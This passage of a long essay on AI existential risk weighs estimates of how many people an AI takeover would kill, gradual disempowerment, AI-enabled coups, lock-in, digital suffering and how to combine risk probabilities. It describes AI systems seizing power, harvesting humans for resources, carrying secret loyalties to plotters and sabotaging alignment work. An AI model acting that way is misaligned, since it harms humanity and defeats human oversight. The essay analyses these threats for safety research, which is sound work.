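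Some of Greenblatt's readers put the chance that AIs would care about people even a little far below his 85%. One commenter on the Redwood Research site goes no higher than 10% to 15%, with most of that coming from possible trade with aliens and only about 1% from preferences that AIs acquire in training. The commenter reasons that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover. This argument is convincing for kindness that developers instil on purpose, but less so for accidental kindness, since an AI could like people slightly and still want power more. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% gives a chance of extinction of about 86%, which is not far from Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

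An AI that slightly prefers human survival might also devote no resources to it. One critic points out that someone who much prefers peaches to apples just buys peaches, rather than spending a small part of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but give them up for one extra galaxy, which is an enormous gain even if it is only a billionth of what the AI could have. Greenblatt answers that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a small amount of resources. He thinks that even people with fairly utilitarian views, who mostly judge actions by their total benefit, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The critic accepts this about humans but doubts that it applies to AIs produced by reinforcement learning. If the critic is right, 85% is too high even if most AIs would like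 to have people around.

An AI could also care about people in a way that would not save anyone alive today. Soares thinks it fairly likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but expects it to build an optimised copy of them instead of keeping the originals. The commenter with the 10% to 15% estimate imagines crude simulated people who praise the AI all day.

### Few deaths or almost everyone

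Greenblatt's average includes many futures in which a takeover kills a large share of humanity but not all of it. John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, thinks such futures are unlikely. He argues that if people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them.

Levin adds that societies tend to withstand a threat until their defences fail, and then suffer enormous losses. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are just violent enough to kill half of the passengers.

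He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against distant galaxies. He says that when today's models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona. A superintelligence with similar faults might kill everyone even if doing so severely harmed its own interests.

Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny fraction of people alive, as if in a zoo. He gives 8% to a death toll between 1% and 99%, and 63% to one below 1%. These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. He doesn't show how he gets this number, but it is what follows if the 29% and the 8% are the only takeovers and the 8% lose half of their people on average:

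(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89

On this reading, Levin assumes that no takeover kills fewer than 1% of people. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were for nearly bloodless takeovers, the expected toll would fall to about 70%. His arguments against middling death tolls don't rule out nearly bloodless takeovers, so they support his forecast that middling tolls are unlikely better than they support the 89%.

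The comparison with airliners is also imperfect, because all the passengers are in the same crash, while people live all over the world. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, the kind of toll that Levin considers unlikely. But an AI at war with humanity, unlike the plague, might hunt down the survivors.

### How hard it is to kill every human being

An AI that tried to kill everyone might fail. In 2025 a team at RAND, the American research organisation, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, summarises its conclusions in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered for AI to be a clear extinction threat. Even a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, and Vermeer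 thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. They thought nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They couldn't rule out extinction through engineered pandemics or deliberate changes to the climate, but thought that either would be immensely difficult and that neither could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and carry on after society collapsed. The team expects any attempt to fail if even one of these conditions isn't met.

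These obstacles are much smaller after a takeover. An AI that rules the world already controls the physical systems, no longer has to hide and can spend centuries looking for the last survivors. It would still need the goal of killing everyone and an economy that runs without human workers. RAND's conclusions are therefore better evidence against a sudden extinction before or during a takeover than against a later one.

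The RAND team and Greenblatt considered different routes to extinction, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The RAND team, which concluded that extinction could not happen by accident, examined nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Greenblatt thinks extinction would most likely be a by-product of industry, but he has in mind an industry large enough to boil the oceans. Anyone who doubts that AI could build one has good reason, given RAND's conclusion, to lower Greenblatt's 15% estimate.

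### Extinction that no AI intends

AI could also help to kill everyone without any AI intending to. Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician whose safety institute Gowers advises, use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans. Their paper, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sorts omnicides involving AI into five types by who intended to kill, and tells a story about each.

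| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy, farms give way to solar panels, and people starve |
| States | Automated armies keep retaliating against one another until the war is worldwide |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases a pathogen |
| Individuals | People who want humanity gone plan a global attack with the help of AI |
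| AI | AI systems take over in a war and later use the surviving humans as raw material |

A disaster that fits several types goes under the first one that applies. An intention to kill some people is enough, so a war belongs under "states" even if no government meant to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates because they are concerned with killing.

Only the last story requires an AI that intends to kill, and even there the AIs don't hate anyone. They keep the survivors of the war comfortable and entertained until robots can run the economy without people. Then the AIs harvest the biosphere, including people, for fuel and building materials. Greenblatt would attribute these deaths to industrial expansion.

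The scenario in which nobody intends human extinction is harder to fit into Greenblatt's calculation. Robots win legal rights, take jobs and eventually become eligible to hold office, until humans are a small minority of both consumers and voters. Growing food then becomes less profitable than powering machines. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power that AIs gain through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour, so his 25% may not cover this scenario. Sparing people would take few resources, but that might not protect them much. Every robot-run company could mildly prefer that humans survive, yet any company that kept its land for crops would lose business to those that didn't.

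Critch and Tsimerman offer these stories as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are. The story of the robot economy is coherent, but it is hard to believe that robots who listen so well that people befriend them and campaign for their rights would then let billions of those people starve.

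## Catastrophes that leave humanity alive

If the robot economy in Critch and Tsimerman's story kept growing food for people, everyone might live comfortably, but humanity could still have permanently lost control of its future. An AI takeover that left survivors would have a similar result. Several other catastrophes could leave humanity alive, and most don't require AI to disobey anyone.

### Sudden and accumulative catastrophes

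In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe, the kind people often imagine, is an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects beyond recovery. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms from many AI systems build up and weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do lasting damage.

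A superintelligence could harm every part of society at once, whereas ordinary AI systems damage particular parts, such as banking or the news, and the damage spreads from there. Kasirzadeh expects partial recoveries along the way, so people could easily believe the worst was over.

In 2023, Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on AI ethics, were not as "existentially serious" as his own worries about existential risk. Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate the two, because surveillance, misinformation and job losses could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe. Her argument depends on AI damaging society faster than society can repair itself. She leaves open how to tell when the damage has reached a critical level, which makes her hypothesis hard to test.

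### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this idea "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. They observe that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies and states must use it or fall behind their competitors. Wages shrink, so governments come to depend on taxing AI companies instead of workers. Strikes and mass resignations stop being a threat. AI also produces most of what people read and watch, and may gradually persuade them that machines should make the important decisions. Each change makes the others easier, and all of this can happen without any AI planning it.

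Countries that live off oil are a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, points to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state earns most of its income from oil and so has less reason to look after its citizens. The paper also says that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. But Saudi Arabia may be a better example because its citizens are fairly well off and still can't vote out their government. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This fits the paper's main recommendation to pass the tax early, while governments still need their citizens.

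The idea reached a wider public this autumn. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem". Marshall's *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026) warns that key decisions across society may soon pass from humans to machines. There is much less evidence that this is happening. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. One would expect this shift at the beginning of gradual disempowerment, but also if AI simply became a useful tool.

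People could lose influence even while they keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. For example, a newspaper whose editors print whatever their AI suggests could work faster than one whose editors think for themselves, and drive it out of business. Humans would still hold every job in the surviving newsroom, but their values would have less effect on what people read.

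Such changes are not necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if political institutions survive. Voters might still elect a president, who signs laws that an AI wrote and no human can properly assess. People might be unable to regain influence because nobody remembers how to run a hospital or a power grid without AI, so switching it off would kill millions. They might also be unable to regain it because they no longer have anything their rulers need.

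### Whether anyone would stay in charge

Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, accepts in his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that human wages may disappear, but points out that somebody will own the machines. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remains. People with money would also decide which films and ideas sell, even if AI made all of them.

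Davidson therefore expects fewer people to hold power, which he considers a serious danger, but he doesn't expect all humans to lose it. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose control of systems that obey them. There are few enough of them to make a deal, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

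A person can keep a title and lose the power that went with it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. An AI that runs a ministry might serve the ministry's interests and leave the minister only to sign documents. Owning shares doesn't fully protect people either, because property depends on courts and police. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but that would be impossible in an economy with no use for human labour.

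The royal example also supports the other side. English kings lost their power partly through force, not just because officials quietly took over their work. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688 after an invasion. If leaders resist losing control to AI, the result might look more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned", which ordinarily means that an AI does what its developer intends. Gradual disempowerment may not require misalignment in that sense, because an aligned AI could still help one company beat another in a race that leaves both worse off. If "aligned" means that AI reliably protects the interests of humanity as a whole, then gradual disempowerment does require misalignment, almost by definition.

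Davidson tries to build the most convincing scenario he can. About twenty AI companies compete, and businesses gain an advantage by using AIs that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Their owners come to accept that an AI will spend some resources on its own projects, even pointless ones. Most customers prefer assistants that play down the long-term danger, and the few people who refuse to use such systems become poorer and less influential. Davidson found this scenario more persuasive than he had expected, but it requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for years while millions of AIs work on fixing the problem. He suspects that those AIs would either solve it or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would bring back the familiar danger of AI seeking power.

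He also questions whether handing over control is always bad. He argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could themselves. This objection is reasonable, but less reassuring if people can't take the decisions back when they change their minds.

### Whether people would resist

Kulveit's scenario also leaves out most of the opposition one would expect. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe a society that moves towards disaster without seriously resisting. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce movements and laws that counter harmful changes. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that an invention opens a door, but people still choose whether to walk through it. *How to Count AIs* (2026),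 a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, adds that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

This is a good reason to doubt that the scenario will unfold as smoothly as described. But people's power to resist depends on leverage that AI may take away. A general strike works because the country can't function without its workers, and soldiers can bring down a government by refusing to shoot. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed in the next few years than after most of the economy runs without people. Davidson is more hopeful, because a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and use AI to solve it.

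Jedlička thinks the transition might not be peaceful even with resistance, because the expectation of superintelligence could set off major conflict before any such system exists. He calls this upheaval a "social singularity". A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can ruin the bank in a similar way, because customers rush to withdraw their money.

Gradual disempowerment belongs with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks because it comes from many small changes, but it doesn't quite fit her definition, which includes a final trigger and a collapse. Kulveit's scenario could instead end with a booming economy and working infrastructure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which people who have lost their jobs to AI can no longer afford what they need to survive.

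### Power grabs

The leaders who Davidson thinks would stay in charge are themselves a danger. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to seizing a country, the need for other people's help. Would-be dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city. Elite commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Robot soldiers programmed to obey the plotters would have stormed the building.

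Suppose AI has replaced many of the people in an army and a government. A head of state could openly order these systems to obey him instead of the law. A company executive could secretly train AI to be loyal to him, then sell it to the government. If that AI helped build the next generation, it could pass the loyalty on. A small group with sole access to the most capable AI could also use it to plan a coup, hack opponents and win over the public. Once in power, the new rulers could use AI to watch everyone and stop a revolt before it begins.

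*Here Are The Pathways* includes "successful alignment to bad values" among the routes to a totalitarian regime, since a dictator could use an AI that perfectly follows its owner's intentions. Such power grabs are very different from the misaligned takeovers that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. *Here Are The Pathways* also notes that there has been little empirical work on the problem, and recommends audits that look for secret loyalties.

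Such a coup would still be difficult. Armies usually test equipment for years before they rely on it, and different branches might use systems from different companies. Rival companies and foreign governments would have AI of their own. Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders, which would make it a better safeguard than a conscript who might obey out of fear. But these protections only help if they are in place before someone attempts a coup, and the people who can require them may be the ones who would benefit from leaving them out. A company with a lead of a few months might also pull further ahead of its rivals quickly if AI speeds up its research.

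People who used AI to stage a coup would also risk losing control of the AI. A commenter on the online summary of the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would have to trust the AI to seize power, and couldn't easily have people supervise it at the same time. A misaligned system might keep power for itself. If it handed power over as instructed, that would be good evidence that alignment was working, but the coup would still be bad for the citizens.

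A coup can be decisive in Kasirzadeh's sense because it may take only a single night, though she mainly has superintelligence in mind. A president who replaces independent officials with obedient AI over ten years is closer to the accumulative pattern. In either case, seizing one country would be an existential catastrophe only if the regime lasted and either dominated the rest of the world or inspired enough imitators.

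### Lock-in

Dictatorships have always ended eventually, because the ruler dies, the heirs want different things, generals stage a coup, or a neighbour invades. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that general AI could remove most of these causes.

A dead ruler's written instructions are vague, and later generations can interpret them as they like. An AI that had learned the ruler's values in detail could apply them to cases the ruler never considered. The regime could store exact copies of the AI's memory in many places and replace any that became corrupted. AI officials and police could regularly compare themselves with the original to make sure their goals had not changed. If the regime ruled the whole world, it would also have no foreign enemies. Finnveden and his coauthors conclude that such institutions could pursue almost any set of values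 for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Some simple arithmetic shows how unusual this would be. If a regime has the same small probability *p* of falling each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

and it has even odds of lasting about 0.69/p years. At 1% a year, that is 69 years, which happens to be how long the Soviet Union existed. For even odds of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be about 0.00007%. No human government has come anywhere near this.

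Copies could make such a low risk possible, at least for the loss of a regime's original values. Suppose there are nine copies, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and that the majority repairs any damaged ones every December. The original values are lost only if at least five copies go wrong in the same year. The probability of this is roughly

126 × 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.000000013

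where 126 is the number of ways to choose five copies out of nine. That is about one chance in 80 million. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, however, and copies of the same mind may all have the same weakness. A flaw in their design, or an argument that persuaded one of them to change its values, might affect all nine at once. Copying is therefore a much better protection against forgetting than against a shared mistake.

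Researchers also define lock-in differently. One definition in *What is lock-in?* requires only that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time. Riedel's narrower 2021 definition involves a world order headed by a single AI decision-maker whose values never change. An arms race that no country could ever risk leaving would meet the first definition but not the second.

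Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but he later called it one of the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admits that his discussion was "pretty hand-wavy" and not backed by an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* later filled some of that gap, but it argues that lock-in would be technically feasible, which is a weaker claim than that it is likely. For lock-in to happen, somebody would have to defeat every rival, want their values to last forever, and align the AI almost perfectly. If the alignment were slightly wrong, the regime might be very stable and still not do what its founder wanted.

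Lock-in could also preserve something good, such as a ban on slavery. Even so, fixing any generation's values for ever would be risky. If the European empires of 1700 had fixed theirs, slavery might still be legal.

A coup or other decisive event could cause lock-in suddenly. Lock-in could also happen slowly, if the people who might have changed a system lose the ability to do so. Gradual disempowerment could become permanent this way without anyone choosing it.

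### Mass death and collapse

Even without goals of its own, AI could also help kill millions or billions of people and leave the rest free to rebuild. In a war, automated weapons and warning systems could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether an attack is real, when waiting might mean defeat. AI could give a small group the expertise to release an engineered disease, a task that previously required a large team of specialists. An attack on shared software could cut off electricity, water and payments in many countries at once.

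Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a hypothetical scenario. By 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos are so common that people no longer know which reports to believe, and governments watch their citizens constantly. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Unstable financial markets crash, and people who stopped trusting official information years ago begin to riot. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without the earlier damage might have recovered from the same blackout in a few weeks.

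Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local crisis can become global. This interconnection is a good reason to think that a collapse could affect every country, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. The world economy recovered from COVID-19 fairly quickly, and some of the same connections helped, since vaccines designed in one country soon protected people in others.

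History gives some grounds for optimism about recovery. Europe took roughly two centuries to regain the population it had before the Black Death, but its institutions survived and its technology continued to improve. Suppose something much worse killed 90% of humanity. The remaining 800 million people would be about as many as lived in 1750. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would reach eight billion again after

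ln(10) / ln(1.01) ≈ 231 years

or a little over two centuries. Survivors would also have advantages that people in 1750 lacked, including modern crops, libraries, and large amounts of refined metal in abandoned cities. Farming also began separately in several parts of the world, which suggests that civilisation did not depend on one lucky accident.

Other facts make recovery less certain. People have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, so a second industrial revolution might be slower. Smoke from a nuclear war could ruin harvests for years, and a population in poor health wouldn't grow at 1% a year. Someone who meant to cause the disaster might strike again. Still, humanity seems very likely to recover from losing a tenth of its people. It seems more likely than not to recover from losing nine-tenths, especially if Vermeer of RAND is right that a few thousand people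 would be enough, though nobody has direct evidence about a disaster that large.

Even if the population recovered, the new societies might be less free than those they replaced, and the country that suffered least could be strong enough to rule the others permanently. These societies would also face the dangers of AI again once they could build it. Even a reversible catastrophe could therefore lead to irreversible harm.

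### Suffering on a vast scale

Some researchers worry less about what humanity might lose than about "s-risks", the risks of suffering far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, works mainly on preventing them.

The victims could be people under a cruel regime that never ends. Most of the concern, however, is about digital minds, meaning computer programs that have experiences. If such minds are possible, companies could copy them as easily as any other software. A company that ran a million of them at a hundred times human speed would create a hundred million years of experience every year. If the work distressed them, their distress could continue for a long time without anyone intending to be cruel. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives the example of an AI that simulates people in great detail to predict their behaviour,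 then deletes the simulations.

People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, many of them after short and miserable lives on factory farms. Customers want cheap meat, though few want animals to suffer, and the animals can't vote or go on strike. Digital minds could be in the same position, and freeing them would become harder as the economy came to rely on their work. Lock-in would make this worse if the permanent values gave digital minds no protection.

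The most obvious objection is that computers may never feel anything. A chatbot's claim to be in pain is little evidence that it is, because it learned from human writing and would probably describe pain the same way if it felt nothing. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues accept this uncertainty but argue there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future. They recommend that companies start assessing their systems now. Companies that wait for proof could have billions of suffering programs before they decide that the question matters.

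One could also object that suffering has no obvious use. A company that could choose between distressed workers and happy ones might as well choose the happy ones, and the future could contain vast numbers of digital minds whose lives go extremely well. This makes suffering less likely wherever people recognise it and can easily prevent it. But they might not recognise it, and humanity could live through a moral disaster of this kind without ever finding out, like the citizens in Greaves's example who don't know that their dictator can never be overthrown.

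Vast suffering would probably build up as more and more companies used digital workers, and wouldn't need a trigger or a collapse. A decisive event such as a takeover could also cause it, if the AI in charge didn't care about other minds.

### How the outcomes compare

The table describes each outcome on its own, although one can lead to another.

| Outcome | Deaths | Can people reverse it? | Must AI be misaligned? | Decisive or accumulative? |
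|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly none, but many if people can't afford to live | Probably at first, with more difficulty later | Disputed | Accumulative, perhaps without a final collapse |
| Power grab | Few in a quick coup, many in a civil war | Yes, while rivals or the public can still resist | No, the plotters need AI that obeys them | Usually decisive |
| Lock-in | Possibly none | Hardly ever, by definition | No | Either |
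| Mass death or collapse | Millions to billions | Probably, though it could take centuries | No | Either |
| Vast suffering | Possibly none | In principle, if people recognise it | No | Usually accumulative |

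## The argument that several bad outcomes add up

Someone could think each of these catastrophes unlikely and still see a substantial chance that at least one of them happens. The case for AI safety work would then depend much less on extinction than the public debate suggests. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could lead to several distinct bad outcomes, each of them reasonably likely.
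2. Each outcome would be grave and hard to reverse.
3. Work done now can make these outcomes less likely.
4. Safety work therefore deserves priority, even if AI probably won't cause extinction.

Nielsen (2025) notes that many people find it implausible that a superintelligence would go rogue and so dismiss existential risk altogether. He considers this a mistake, because the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily.

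### Christiano's 2023 figures

Christiano's 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future, which he published in 2023, is the sum of three figures.

| Outcome within ten years of powerful AI | Probability | Most people die | Most people survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 11% | 11% |
| Mass death without a takeover | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| Some other irreversible failure | 15% | 0% | 15% |
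| Total | 46% | 20% | 26% |

The 22% consists of 15% for takeover by AI systems that people build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those AIs then build. The 9% includes more destructive wars and terrorism. The last 15% covers futures such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, or a kind of collective madness caused by rapid change.

Bad futures in which most people survive account for 26 of the 46 percentage points. That share may be slightly too high, because Christiano counted only deaths in the first ten years, and a takeover could kill people later. He said that only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his day job. His autumn 2026 figures cover much shorter periods, so they don't replace the 46%.

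Other people divide the risk differently. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction makes up at least three-quarters of his total, so the other bad outcomes add little to his reasons for concern.

Another researcher replied to Christiano with a rough estimate of their own. They gave a 40% chance that AI becomes able to take over the world before people solve alignment, and a 10% chance that misuse of AI ruins the future. They also set aside 33% for futures that fit none of their categories. Applied to the remaining 67%, these figures give

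takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24%

misuse: 0.67 × 0.10 ≈ 7%

or 31% for doom, which leaves 36% for things going well. The takeover figure is almost the same as Christiano's 22%, but the figure for everything else is 7%, compared with his 24%. The researcher thought the world was so robust that it would take active effort to derail it. A society that went through a terrible war or a period of confusion would, on this view, usually recover.

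The two researchers disagree less than these totals suggest. Christiano answered that he also considers the world fairly robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures, where no similar force pushes society back on course. The other researcher apparently agreed. The 33% that this researcher left unexplained may also include some of what Christiano counted as irreversible failure.

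### How to combine the probabilities

Christiano could add his figures because he had put each future into only one category. If no two outcomes can both happen, they are exclusive, and the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their chances. Suppose someone gives 5% to a ruinous engineered pandemic, 8% to an AI takeover and 10% to a permanent dictatorship. If these are exclusive, the chance that one of them happens is 23%.

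Risks are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the chances of the others. Two or three of them could then happen together, and simple addition would count those futures more than once. The solution is to work out the chance of avoiding all three and subtract it from 1:

1 − (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90) ≈ 0.213

or about 21%. The difference is small here but can be large for bigger risks. Three risks of 40% would add up to an impossible 120%, whereas the correct total for independent risks is 78%.

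In reality, AI risks are probably correlated, meaning that they tend to occur in the same futures. A reckless race between companies, for example, could make all three disasters more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a race, that the three risks are 25%, 40% and 50% if it happens, and that they are zero if it doesn't. Each risk still has the same overall probability as before (0.20 × 25% = 5%, and so on), but the chance of at least one disaster is now

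0.20 × [1 − (0.75 × 0.60 × 0.50)] = 0.155

or 15.5%. If the pandemic and the takeover could happen only in futures that also contained the dictatorship, the total would fall to 10%. It can't go any lower, because the chance of at least one disaster can't be smaller than the chance of the likeliest one. Anyone who accepts the three figures must therefore accept a total between 10% and 23%.

### Whether the outcomes are distinct and likely

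Adding up the chances of several bad outcomes can count the same future more than once. A general who uses AI to conquer the world and rule it for ever has carried out a power grab, caused lock-in and disempowered nearly everyone. Someone who gives each of these a 10% chance and adds them up gets 30%, though the chance of at least one happening could be as low as 10%. Christiano avoided this by counting only the deaths that would happen without a takeover. People who make informal lists rarely take such care. Adding up figures from different researchers would be even worse, because their categories overlap.

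It is also easy to invent more disasters. If ten independent disasters each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even if none of them seems alarming by itself. A long list can make at least one disaster look almost certain, just as splitting any disaster into a long chain of steps can make it look unlikely. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) writes that people who worry about AI tend to say things can go wrong in many separate ways, but he isn't so sure.

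Christiano himself once gave a reason to distrust long lists of bad outcomes. *AN #80*, an issue of a newsletter on alignment research, summarises his view that there can't be many things that each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, or there would be no value left. Seven such reductions would leave about 48% of the original value, and 22 would leave about 10%. We should therefore be sceptical at first of any new claim of a 10% reduction. But good evidence can overcome that scepticism, and the argument is much stronger against a list of twenty disasters than against a list of three.

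A short list of scenarios can mislead too. In *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people who judge each scenario separately tend to assume that everything they haven't thought of will turn out fine. He thinks good outcomes are possible but that people will have to engineer them. The researcher who set aside 33% for the unknown avoided assuming either success or disaster, though the resulting estimate is much vaguer. In any case, the number of scenarios someone can describe is poor evidence of risk, since describing fifty possible wars instead of one doesn't make war more likely.

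AI might also have many good outcomes, such as curing diseases, ending poverty or helping to prevent wars. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave extremely good outcomes a higher average probability than extremely bad ones. But this is compatible with Christiano's estimate, which leaves a 54% chance that humanity doesn't irreversibly damage its future, and a large chance of a wonderful future is also a reason to protect it.

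Good outcomes are a more serious objection when safety work would delay them. Gowers calculates that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year. If a slowdown achieved that reduction but delayed a complete cure for cancer by a year, it would cause more deaths than it prevented, at least among people alive today. This objection applies to slowing AI down for a small gain in safety, not to research that makes AI safer without delaying it.

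### Whether they are all grave and permanent

Like "doom," "xrisk" can cover outcomes of very different severity. In *ASI existential risk*, the text of his 2025 talk, Nielsen openly uses it as shorthand that includes disasters that might "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. He does so because the analysis overlaps and because a lesser disaster could set off a chain of events ending in extinction. Even the 9% in Christiano's sum is ambiguous. He called it a probability of extinction in one place and a probability that most people die in another, and later admitted that he had been imprecise.

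The obvious answer is to weight each outcome by how bad it is. If a ruined future in which most people survive is one-tenth as bad as one in which most people die, Christiano's 26 points count as 2.6, and his weighted total is 22.6 instead of 46. If the two are equally bad, the total stays at 46. Some people would treat them as almost equally bad. The speaker in *Will AI end everything?*, for example, is mainly interested in whether humans will get to bring about a great long-term future, and less in whether AI will literally kill everyone.

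Claims that a bad outcome would be permanent are harder to defend, because every dictatorship so far either has fallen or is too recent for anyone to know how long it will last. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* objects to treating "good future" and "irreversibly messed up future" as the only possibilities. They imagine an immortal dictator whose power depends on AI. Nobody knows what ten thousand years of life would do to a human mind, but people seem to become slightly more agreeable with age, so even a tyrant might eventually mellow.

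The commenter then imagines a 10% chance of a lasting utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand years of tyranny, after which the same odds apply again. The average number of tyrannies before the utopia is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the expected wait is 9,000 years. The very long-run future would still almost certainly be good. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe by how much of the future's expected value is lost, so the first tyranny might not count as one.

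But 9,000 years is longer than all of recorded history, and hundreds of generations would live under tyranny. The commenter agrees that anyone facing such odds should slow down and try to improve them. The second premise therefore doesn't require the tyranny to be permanent, though someone who cares mainly about the very distant future will find a merely long one much less important. The commenter also thinks rule by a group that AI keeps stable is far more likely than rule by one immortal person. The group's rule wouldn't depend on a single ruler's psychology, so it might last much longer.

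### Whether work now can help

Christiano's 2023 estimates assume that effort makes a large difference. He put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody tries to prevent one, compared with 15% given the efforts he expected. That 35-percentage-point reduction is the effect of everything that companies, researchers and governments might do, so it doesn't show how much one more researcher or law would achieve. Christiano also doubted that a world with no effort at all was a fully coherent scenario.

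Some outcomes add more to the total risk than to the case for acting now. One reader was surprised that Christiano considered collective madness roughly as likely as takeover, and suggested that preventing it could be a great opportunity because so few people work on it. Another replied that collective madness would probably be much harder to influence because it would happen later, when people already had huge numbers of superhuman AI systems to help them. If so, most of the useful work on this problem can't be done yet.

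Work against one danger can also make another worse. Nielsen argues that much alignment research, however well intended, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. Reliable alignment would also help anyone who wanted an obedient army for a coup. Suppose that alignment research halves the 8% risk of takeover in the earlier example but raises the 10% risk of dictatorship to 12%. If the risks are independent, the total becomes

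1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.88) ≈ 0.197

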